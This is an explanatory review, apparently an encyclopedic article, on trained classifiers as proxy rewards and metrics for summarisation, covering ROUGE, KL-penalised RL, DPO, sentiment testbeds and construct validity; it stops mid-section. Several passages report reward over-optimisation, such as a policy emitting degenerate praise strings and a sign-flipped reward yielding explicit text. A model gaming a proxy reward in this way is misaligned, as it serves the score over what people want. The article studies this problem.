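# Trained classifiers as proxy rewards and evaluation metrics for summarisation

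## How a classifier comes to score summaries

Text summarisation turns a long document into a short text that keeps its most important content. Developers of summarisers, the programs that do this, need to judge the quality of many thousands of summaries, more than they can pay people to read. They often use a trained classifier instead, a model that has learned from labelled examples to predict, for instance, whether a text is positive in tone, whether it is toxic, or whether a source document supports it. Researchers train summarisers to raise the classifier's score, use the score to compare finished summarisers, or do both. The score is a better measure of quality the more closely the classifier's label matches what a careful reader would want from a summary.

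*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which compares summarisers and methods for evaluating them, divides summarisers into extractive ones, which pick sentences out of the document, and abstractive ones, which write new sentences. For both kinds, the task has many acceptable answers. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) starts from the premise that no single best summary exists. In *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński and colleagues, 2019), people who were asked to summarise the parts of a news article they considered most important easily identified the main topic but disagreed about which sentences mattered.

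People who judge summaries therefore usually rate separate qualities. Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence (the sentences build on one another), consistency (the source supports every statement), fluency (each sentence is well formed) and relevance (the summary keeps to the important content). Clark and colleagues (2023) instead used six yes-or-no questions for *SEAHORSE*, a collection of about 96,000 rated summaries in six languages. Raters saw only the summary while they judged whether it was comprehensible, free of needless repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged whether all the summary's information came from it, whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether it was concise. Some of these qualities, such as consistency and relevance, depend on how the summary relates to its document, so a score computed without the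 document cannot check them.

The relations are also harder to judge. Two of Clark and colleagues' raters gave the same answer 97% of the time on repetition and 68% on main ideas. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports that annotators asked to use the four SummEval qualities barely agreed in early trials. The *target quality* is whatever the evaluator wants to know about a summary, usually as careful readers would judge it, and researchers measure even this with error.

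Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. TL;DR contains about three million Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with bullet-point summaries written by people, and XSum pairs BBC News articles with single-sentence summaries.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) was the standard score for summaries before classifiers, and it remains standard alongside them. It counts the words that a machine's summary shares with a *reference summary*, which a person wrote for the same document. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the overlap by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the machine's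 summary gives precision. Papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

If the reference is "the council approved the new bridge", the summary "the council rejected the new bridge" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.83 because it shares five of its six words with the reference, although it is false. The true summary "Councillors voted for a crossing" gets zero because it shares no words with it.

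Length also distorts the score. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, tested a chat model on summarising short conversations before any training on that task. Its summaries averaged 39 words longer than the references, with a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.21. After training, they averaged about three words longer than the references. Precision rose to 0.50 but recall fell to 0.56, so the longer summaries score higher if only recall is measured.

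Fabbri and colleagues tested how well ROUGE tracks human judgement. They ranked summarisers by average ROUGE score and by average expert mark, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings place in the same order minus the share that they place in opposite orders. For ROUGE-1, tau was 0.53 on consistency, 0.41 on relevance and 0.25 on coherence. For ROUGE-L on coherence, it was 0.07, hardly better than chance. These figures measure *system-level agreement*, which concerns averages over many summaries. *Summary-level agreement* measures whether a score puts individual summaries in the right order, and a score can do better at one than at the other.

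ROUGE's agreement with human judgement also appears to weaken as summarisers improve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people choose between pairs of summaries and checked which one ROUGE scored higher. ROUGE matched the human choice about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained to imitate reference summaries. On summaries from their better models, which were trained on human preferences, the match fell to about 50%, which is chance. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) finds a similar weakness on summaries by recent large language models and attributes it to paraphrase, though ROUGE-1 still correlated substantially with human judgement on patent documents, where exact terms matter. Even so, *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarisation papers in recent proceedings of three language-technology conferences.

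BERTScore, which that survey found in 44% of the papers, partly solves this problem. It compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, so a synonym no longer counts as a mismatch. But it still needs a reference summary, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) notes that neither BERTScore nor ROUGE can detect factual errors.

The references themselves have faults. Clark and colleagues' raters judged only 54% of the human-written references fully attributable to their articles. Fabbri and colleagues found that some CNN/Daily Mail references were padded with hyperlinks and click-bait for other stories. Their experts gave the references 4.47 out of 5 for consistency and 3.26 for coherence, lower than the 4.98 and 4.16 they gave to the first three sentences of the article. A summary can therefore closely resemble such references without being good. Good references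 are also expensive, and a new document has none, so a program cannot use ROUGE to choose among candidate summaries of it. These are the main reasons researchers looked for scores that need only the summary, or the summary and its source.

### From text to log odds

A classifier built on a neural network turns the words it receives into a long list of numbers, and its last layer combines them into a single number, z. For a classifier with two labels, z is the *log odds* of a label such as "positive": the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. Going the other way,

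p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Log odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135, or about 0.88. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log odds of −2 mean a probability of 0.12. Either the probability or the log odds can serve as the *classifier score*, but the choice affects training. As the log odds rise from 4 to 6, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. A summariser trained on log odds is still rewarded for making a clearly positive text more positive.

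The training examples determine what a classifier's label means. Solway trained a scoring model to separate a dataset's own summaries from five kinds of bad output: random tokens, summaries of other documents, correct summaries with their words shuffled, summaries that trail off into repetition, and copies of the input. Such a model can learn to give gibberish and irrelevant summaries low scores, but these examples don't teach it to catch a fluent summary containing one invented fact. Solway lists hallucinations as a type of bad example still to be added.

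A sentiment classifier ordinarily takes one text, while an *entailment classifier* takes two, here a document and a summary, and predicts whether the document supports the summary. Clark and colleagues also gave their models both the article and the summary, and trained a separate model for each of their six qualities.

A *reward model* is a classifier too, although its training data look different. Stiennon and colleagues showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their model gives each summary y of a post x a number r(x, y), and it treats the difference as log odds:

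probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A summary that leads by 2 points is predicted to be preferred with probability 0.88, by the same conversion as before. Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

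In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics are largely the same subject with different terminology, because both build classifiers that score the quality of generated text. He does not think reward models and metrics can replace each other, because a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

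### Training a summariser on the score

A score such as ROUGE doesn't directly show how to adjust a summariser, because it is computed after the summariser has chosen its words, and counting words is not a differentiable operation. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The summariser writes a summary, receives a score, and shifts its probabilities towards summaries that scored higher. The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible summary y of a document x. It starts as a copy of an existing model, the *reference policy* ρ, which stays fixed and is unrelated to reference summaries.

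1. Sample: draw a document x and have the policy write a summary y.
2. Score: compute r(x, y) with the classifier.
3. Penalise: subtract β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], a charge for making this summary more probable than the reference policy does. The constant β sets the price.
4. Update: change the policy's parameters so that summaries with a better-than-expected result become more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can go.

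Suppose the policy has come to write some summary with ten times the probability that the reference policy gives it. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the charge is 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm of the ratio is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the reference policy, which researchers measure in nats, the unit that belongs to natural logarithms. Over many rounds the training therefore pushes up

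E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ),

where E is the average over documents and over the summaries the policy writes for them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective with β either fixed or adjusted during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the classifier was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues remark that raising a sentiment score without such a constraint would produce incoherent text. A penalty does not rule out *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising after the target quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

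In Solway's short history of the rewards used in this scheme, researchers began with ROUGE itself. Later they combined ROUGE with the output of an entailment classifier, or used a classifier that distinguishes human summaries from machine ones. After that came reward models trained on human comparisons.

### Four uses of a classifier score

The same number can play quite different parts in an experiment.

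A classifier score is a training reward when it replaces r in the objective above. It is a *proxy reward* if the researcher wants something else and uses the score because it can be computed. The entailment score in the work Solway describes is a proxy reward because its designers wanted better summaries but had no formula for summary quality.

Experimenters sometimes define the classifier's score as the goal itself, which makes it a *stipulated reward*. Ziegler and colleagues did this with the log odds of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so they could measure exactly how well their training method reached a known target. The score can't diverge from the goal in such an experiment, but a high score is no evidence of whether readers would like the text.

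A third possibility is to measure one attribute of finished summaries. Clark and colleagues' model measures attribution, which is whether the article supports the summary, and a researcher can test it against people's answers to the same question. A high average score means that the summaries probably stick to their articles, but it doesn't show whether they are worth reading.

The most ambitious use of a classifier is to treat a higher score as meaning a better summary overall. Reward models trained on people's overall preferences are at least designed for this. Someone who uses a sentiment or toxicity classifier this way needs a separate argument that the attribute it measures rises and falls with overall quality, because it was not designed to measure that quality.

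Slipping from one use to another is easy, since the number on the page looks the same in each.

### A mixed review and three summaries

A classifier's scores can differ widely from a reader's judgement, as an invented example shows. A customer writes in a review of headphones: "The sound is superb and the battery lasts two days. After three weeks the hinge snapped, and the company refused a refund." Three summarisers each produce a one-sentence summary, and a classifier scores each sentence by the log odds that it is positive. A reader who is deciding whether to buy the headphones ranks the same sentences while looking at the review.

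| Summary | Log odds of "positive" | Probability | Rank by score | Rank by reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great sound and battery, but the hinge broke within a month and the company refused a refund." | −0.5 | 0.38 | 3 | 1 |
| "Superb headphones, built to last, from a company with wonderful service." | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| "A pleasant pair of headphones with some nice features." | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 2 |

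The reader ranks the accurate summary first, the vague one second because it says little but misleads less, and the glowing one last because it is false about both the hinge and the service. The classifier ranks them in reverse. Its scores are sensible as a measure of positivity, since the glowing summary is the most positive of the three, and they mislead only when someone treats them as a measure of quality.

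If the score were used as a training reward, it would push the policy towards the glowing falsehood, and the KL penalty might do little to stop it. Suppose the reference policy writes that sentence once in a thousand tries and the trained policy writes it every time. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, while the false sentence scores 5.5 points higher than the accurate summary. The penalty depends on how probable a sentence was to begin with, not on whether it is true.

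A better sentiment classifier would not help, because the review is not among its inputs. If another customer praised the same headphones for surviving three years of daily use and thanked the company for a free repair, the glowing summary would be the best of the three and the one about the broken hinge would be false. A reader would therefore rank the summaries differently, but the classifier would give them the same scores as before. Its ranking must be wrong for at least one of the two reviews, and the same is true of any score computed from the summary alone.

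## Treating a sentiment classifier as the true reward in an experiment

When a summariser trained on human preferences writes poor summaries, the cause is hard to find. The reward model may have inferred the wrong preferences from people's choices, or training may have failed to raise the score it gives the summaries. Asking people to judge the results costs money each time, and a fair comparison of training methods can involve dozens of trained models.

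Experimenters can treat a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and compute it for any text a model writes. They can also simulate a human labeller with a program that picks whichever of two texts the classifier scores higher. If a training method has access only to those picks, the experimenters can measure how much of the hidden reward it recovers.

In these experiments, the model usually continues a text rather than summarising one. A continuation has no source document to misrepresent, so the weakness that caused the glowing headphone summary to rank first doesn't arise.

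### The mock sentiment task

Ziegler and colleagues called their version of the design a "mock sentiment" task. Their policy was a small version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and further training on a collection of books. It received a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and wrote 24 more. The reward was the Amazon-review classifier's log odds for the excerpt and the continuation together.

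Some policies were trained directly on this reward. Others were trained on a reward model, which learned from a simulated labeller that always chose the continuation with the highest log odds in each query. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the policies trained on the reward model reached nearly the same true reward as those trained directly. Both sets of runs targeted a KL divergence of 8 nats, and the result held across five random seeds.

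So comparisons alone can be enough to recover a fairly complicated reward. But we can't assume that people would need the same number of queries, because the simulated labeller never contradicts itself. When real labellers chose the most positive of four continuations, two of them agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time.

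The team also ran the training without the KL penalty. The average score rose to about +8, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, and the policy wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" whatever the excerpt was about. Adding a reward for varied output did not help. These continuations are excellent by the stipulated reward alone, so Ziegler and colleagues treat the penalty as part of the definition of the task. The classifier handles style, and the penalty has to keep the text coherent and on topic.

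### The best possible policy

With a known reward, one can work out which policy is best for a given penalty and see how close training comes to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation. For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible outputs y:

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))].

Since r is the same as β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

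−β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))].

The terms ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) are all positive, but they don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

Z(x) depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the second term. That term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

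The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. When the reward is the log odds and β is 1, that factor is the odds. If a continuation is 20 times as likely to be positive as negative by the classifier's estimate, the policy multiplies its probability by 20 before rescaling.

Suppose that only three continuations are possible. The reference policy usually writes the gloomy one, sometimes the mild one, and seldom the cheerful one.

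| Continuation | Reference probability ρ | Reward r | ρe^r | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 0.6 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Mild | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Cheerful | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Mean reward | 0 | | | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| KL from ρ, in nats | 0 | | | 1.06 | 0.07 |

For β = 1, the entries in the fourth column add up to Z = 3.04, and dividing each by Z gives the fifth column. The best policy has a mean reward of 2.17 and a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, so its objective is 2.17 − 1.06 = 1.11. A policy that always wrote the cheerful continuation would have a higher mean reward of 3, but its KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, which would lower its objective to 3 − 2.30 = 0.70.

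Each value of β gives one point on a graph of mean reward against KL divergence. The points form a curve, the *reward–KL frontier*, and no policy can lie above it. In this example, the first 0.07 nats raise the mean reward by 0.52, while going from 1.06 to 2.30 nats raises it by only another 0.83.

A real language model has far too many possible continuations for such a table. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the frontier by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(r/β). After the 2 million training continuations used in their main experiments, the trained policies still fell well short of the estimated optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not check the frontier far from the reference policy, because the estimate would have needed too many samples. A policy 10 nats away typically writes texts that are about 22,000 (e^10) times more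 probable under it than under the reference policy, so samples from the reference policy hardly ever include them.

### Reward against KL divergence on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues also read the formula for the best policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Two continuations of the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. In the table for β = 1, the cheerful continuation has log(0.66/0.1) = 1.89 and the mild one has log(0.27/0.3) = −0.11. These differ by 2, as do their rewards.

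To predict which of two texts people prefer, a reward model needs only the difference between their rewards, and this difference can be computed from the policy instead. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It takes the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability for each text, and trains the policy so that β times the difference between the two log ratios predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible.

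The experiment tested this on IMDb, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. After some training on the reviews, GPT-2 Large generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, each opening being the first two to eight tokens of a review. A sentiment classifier scored all four continuations, which produced six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

The researchers chose which classifier to treat as the ground truth. They first tried a classifier and language model from a standard software set-up, but the text was poor and the rewards seemed somewhat inaccurate, so they replaced both with larger models. The classifier had to agree reasonably well with their own reading of a review before they could use it as the true reward.

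The experiment included 22 training runs with different methods and settings, such as KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO and values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. Each policy's mean reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy were measured every 100 steps. The fair comparison is between rewards at the same divergence, because almost any method can raise its reward by drifting further from the reference policy. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

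DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score. Because that version had the true reward, its shortfall must come from the optimisation rather than from a faulty reward model. The comparison still depends on how well PPO was run. The experiment used an off-the-shelf implementation and a further-tuned version, on one dataset and with one base model.

### Later versions of the design

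The film-review task became a common way to test new training methods. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent replacements for DPO's loss function, the quantity that training minimises. They tried about 100 candidates on a chatbot benchmark and named one of the best DiscoPOP. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the scaled difference between the log ratios. DiscoPOP mixes this loss with e^(−u), giving e^(−u) more weight as u grows.

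On film reviews, with β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP reached a higher reward than DPO at a lower KL divergence. Lu and colleagues call the classifier a proxy for ground truth, but nothing else in that experiment defines success, so in practice the classifier's score is the true reward by definition.

The known reward also made failures easy to spot. At β = 0.01, the model trained with DiscoPOP got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15, and at β = 2.5 and 5 it collapsed. The paper reports these failures separately and plots only the settings that converged, so the plotted frontier shows how well DiscoPOP can perform when it converges but not how often it does.

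Researchers have kept using the design in 2025 and 2026, with changes to the reward or to the simulated labeller:

- *A labeller who makes mistakes.* The experiment in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds random noise to the classifier's scores before the simulated labeller chooses. The labeller can also reject both texts, which amounts to finding neither acceptable.
- *Labellers who disagree.* *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) has a simulated majority that cares only about brevity and a minority whose score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity.
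- *Methods with and without the truth.* *PITA* (2025), on steering a model while it writes, compares methods that use the classifier's score with methods that have only preferences derived from it. One of the latter did badly, apparently because its reward model had learned little from the preferences.
- *A guard against repetition.* In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), the reward is the probability of the desired sentiment plus the share of words in the text that are different from one another. Training raised it from 1.52 to 1.99, out of a possible 2.

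Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, used IMDb to study how to choose which pairs of texts people should label when the budget is fixed. Their selection methods needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb on both film reviews and chatbot dialogue.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (September 2026) tests small controllers that adjust the internal state of a DPO-trained model. In one comparison on 2,048 prompts, a partial controller reached a reward of 0.916 at a KL divergence of 0.024 nats per token, and the full controller reached 0.963 at 0.043. The full controller got a higher reward but moved further from the reference policy. Neither result therefore dominates the other, and the paper doesn't claim that either controller would be better at equal divergence.

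Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the task looks the same. Rafailov and colleagues summed the divergence over the whole text, while *PITA* and *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* report it at the token level. A divergence of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a 100-token text. The scale of the reward matters too. Log odds are unbounded, but a probability lies between 0 and 1, so with a probability as the reward and β = 1, the best policy can favour one text over another by at most a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to the reference policy.

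Most of these simulated labellers are also simpler than people. DPO and most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that real preferences probably violate this model, partly because people can be inconsistent and intransitive. For example, someone may prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. A labeller who always picks the text with the higher classifier score can't produce such a cycle, so the experiment can't test how a training method handles one. The same is true when experimenters replace the sentiment classifier with a large reward model, as some do.

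### From film reviews to summaries

Rafailov and colleagues had no known reward when they moved on to summarising Reddit posts, because no available function measured the true quality of a summary. They treated this as the normal situation outside controlled experiments. They trained their summarisers on human preferences instead, and used GPT-4 in place of human judges, measuring how often it chose a model's summary over the one a person had written.

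DPO outperformed PPO on summarisation, as it had on the film reviews, but by less than those earlier results might suggest. At their best settings, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won about 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

*Unlikelihood* training fared much worse. It raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected one, without DPO's correction for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The authors could include it in their sentiment experiment, but on summaries it produced mostly meaningless text, and one printed example consists largely of the word "when". They think this happened because nothing limits how far the method lowers the probability of rejected texts. The problem was evidently not severe enough on the sentiment task to rule the method out.

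DiscoPOP's lead also disappeared on summaries. Lu and colleagues compared each method's outputs with summaries that people had preferred, again with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won 88.3% of comparisons and DiscoPOP 87.6%, a gap smaller than the standard errors of about 1.1 points. SLiC, an older method, had been only slightly behind DiscoPOP on film reviews at two values of β, but on summaries it won 63% of length-corrected comparisons, while DiscoPOP won 82%.

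The change of reward can't fully explain this, because the starting models also differed. The film-review experiment started from GPT-2, whereas the summariser started from a model with 7 billion parameters. But a practitioner who picks a method from a sentiment plot also changes all these things at once, so the caution still applies.

Ziegler and colleagues found a similar reversal with human labels on both tasks. They compared *offline* training, in which people judge only the original model's outputs, with *online* training, in which people keep judging the policy's outputs as it changes. For positive story continuations, with 5,000 labels, each version won half the comparisons. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the online version 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. They warn that results vary a good deal between training runs, so some of that gap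 may be noise. Still, anyone who had tested only on sentiment would have concluded that the cheaper offline approach was just as good.

### Whether the reward was worth optimising

A good training method optimises a bad reward as efficiently as a good one. Ziegler and colleagues found this out by accident when a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy close to natural language. Their labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, even from innocent prompts. The optimisation succeeded and the text was fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

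The mock sentiment reward had the right sign but was an imperfect measure of what people regard as positive. To test this, the team compared a policy trained on the classifier's log odds with one trained on human feedback. The feedback consisted of 5,000 choices, in each of which a person picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Both policies continued 1,024 new excerpts from books, and three labellers judged each case. The majority preferred the policy trained on human feedback in 77% of contexts.

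Labellers preferred the policy trained on human feedback to the one trained on the classifier, even though they were judging only sentiment, which the classifier was meant to measure. The most likely explanation is that the classifier had learned from product reviews but was scoring fiction. The few samples in the paper fit this explanation, since the classifier-trained policy's additions read like customer reviews. It continued a scene about a local politician with "I thought it was a great story", and in a tense scene with a man called Gunnar it had someone exclaim "I love this whole room". The policy trained on human feedback mostly made the characters smile and be kind to each other, which is closer to the labellers' instructions to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events.

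With 1,024 excerpts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance in selecting them accounts for little of the 77%. But the paper gives no estimate of how much the result would vary if the policies were retrained. The judges also came from the same labelling company as the people who had supplied the training choices. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a policy can learn the habits of a particular group of labellers. Some of the policy's advantage may reflect those habits rather than better handling of sentiment.

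A classifier trained on fiction might well have come closer, so the 77% is not a general estimate of how much is lost by using a classifier in place of people.

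## When a classifier's score is a valid measure of summary quality

The *validity* of a classifier's score is the degree to which it supports a conclusion drawn from it, such as that one summariser is better than another. An experimenter who defines the score as the goal can't be wrong about what it measures, but a researcher who uses it as evidence of summary quality can be. The sentiment scores of the headphone summaries were good evidence of how positive each summary was but poor evidence of how good it was, so validity has to be judged for each conclusion rather than for the classifier as a whole.

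The concept of validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers usually cannot directly measure the trait that interests them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can use the test without interpreting it. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If the scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to career aims, the anxiety explanation becomes more plausible. Testers call agreement with other measures of the same trait *convergent* evidence, and a lack of correlation with measures of different traits *discriminant* evidence. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation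 and Use*, adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) for language models. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues consider one of the benchmarks, GSM8K, generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths problems, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who takes a high score as a sign of logical reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant tests to 56 benchmarks.

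The same questions arise when the score is a training reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and reward signals as related cases of measurement by proxy. Gehrmann regards research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics as largely the same subject, but his citation analysis found that fewer than 10% of the papers each field cites come from the other.

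Gehrmann gives an example of a problem caused by this separation. One benchmark for reward models tests whether they can pick which of two translations people rated higher. Its designers concluded that hard cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. On hard translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it was correct 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

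### Five premises

Suppose a classifier gives summariser A a higher average score than summariser B, and a researcher concludes that A writes better summaries. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The classifier predicts its label accurately on text like its training examples.
2. It stays accurate on machine-written summaries.
3. The label describes part of summary quality, or something that rises and falls with quality.
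4. The classifier's errors do not favour one summariser over the other.
5. The link between score and quality survives training on the score.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The last premise matters only when someone has trained or selected a summariser to raise the score, because doing so can break a link between score and quality that held before.

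### Accuracy on familiar text

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled examples that come from the same source as its training data but weren't used in training. Its accuracy on these examples can be misleading. If 90% of the summaries in a test set are faithful to their articles, a classifier that calls every summary faithful is right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Checking the correlation between scores and labels reveals this problem, because a score that never changes can't rise and fall with the labels.

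Gehrmann reports how well automatic scores correlate with raters' answers to SEAHORSE's attribution question, based on 7,793 of the dataset's summaries. A classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on SEAHORSE ratings had a correlation of 0.59. General-purpose language models given the same instructions as the raters had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which reason at length before answering.

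The trained classifier had an advantage because it learned from ratings in the same collection, and it may have picked up the raters' habits as well as the concept of attribution. This is a good reason not to conclude that it measures attribution better. It matters less if the goal is to predict how those raters would rate another summary of the same kind, which is all that accuracy on familiar text requires. Gehrmann mentions quirks in the ratings as a possible explanation and notes that other researchers have found that prompted models do better. He leaves open whether prompted models have caught up, and the ones he tested date from 2025 or earlier. They outperformed a strong entailment classifier, so they may still be the best choice when nobody has collected ratings to train on.

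### From training examples to machine summaries

A classifier can do well on its own test set by relying on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an extreme case, a dataset containing only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would separate good texts from bad extremely well on that dataset. The paper calls a feature a *spurious correlate* if it correlates with human ratings in one collection of texts but not in a carefully constructed test.

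Durmus and colleagues looked for a shortcut in how two entailment classifiers, FactCC and DAE, score summaries. FactCC was trained on examples made automatically by altering sentences from news articles, whereas DAE was trained on human annotations of individual words and the grammatical links between them. They ran both classifiers on the SummEval summaries, which 16 systems generated from CNN/Daily Mail articles. They then compared the scores with human ratings of faithfulness and with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article.

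FactCC's scores correlated 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE's correlated 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density. Density alone predicted the ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

Copying tends to make a summary faithful, so even an excellent measure of faithfulness would correlate with density. But it would correlate more strongly with the ratings, whereas both classifiers correlated more strongly with density. If we assume that density correlates with the ratings at about 0.38, as DAE does, then DAE's partial correlation with the ratings is only about 0.15 when density is held constant. This rough estimate suggests that most of DAE's apparent skill on these summaries could come from detecting copied text.

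Shortcuts differ by task. On one conversation dataset, scores from the USL-H metric correlated 0.50 with human ratings of replies and 0.51 with reply length.

To show that a classifier's score measures summary quality, it is best to test the classifier on human ratings of machine summaries, and preferably to train it on them too, as Clark and colleagues did. Even then, the evidence can become outdated, because a classifier that catches the mistakes of older summarisers may miss those of newer ones.

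### Whether the label is part of quality

An entailment classifier measures whether the source supports the summary, which is only part of the summary's quality. A program that copies the least important sentence of every article would get excellent scores.

A researcher can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, such as that A's summaries contain fewer unsupported statements than B's, which requires no assumption about overall quality. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) give similar advice about perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity is useful to report as a rough guide to fluency, but it makes little sense as a research goal because the language model itself is the most fluent summariser by that measure.

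A sentiment classifier's scores may correlate with summary quality in one collection of texts and not in another, because sentiment is not part of summary quality. If nearly all the reviews in a collection are enthusiastic, a cheerful summary will usually be accurate, and the classifier's scores will correlate with readers' ratings. In a collection of complaints, the same classifier would give its highest scores to the summaries that most misrepresent their sources.

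The difficulty also affects reward models, whose labels come from people's overall preferences. Overall preference combines different qualities, and Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the mixture depends on the training comparisons. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset, chosen by how much the raters had agreed about them. The table gives Kendall's tau between each model's scores and the SummEval experts' ratings of news summaries.

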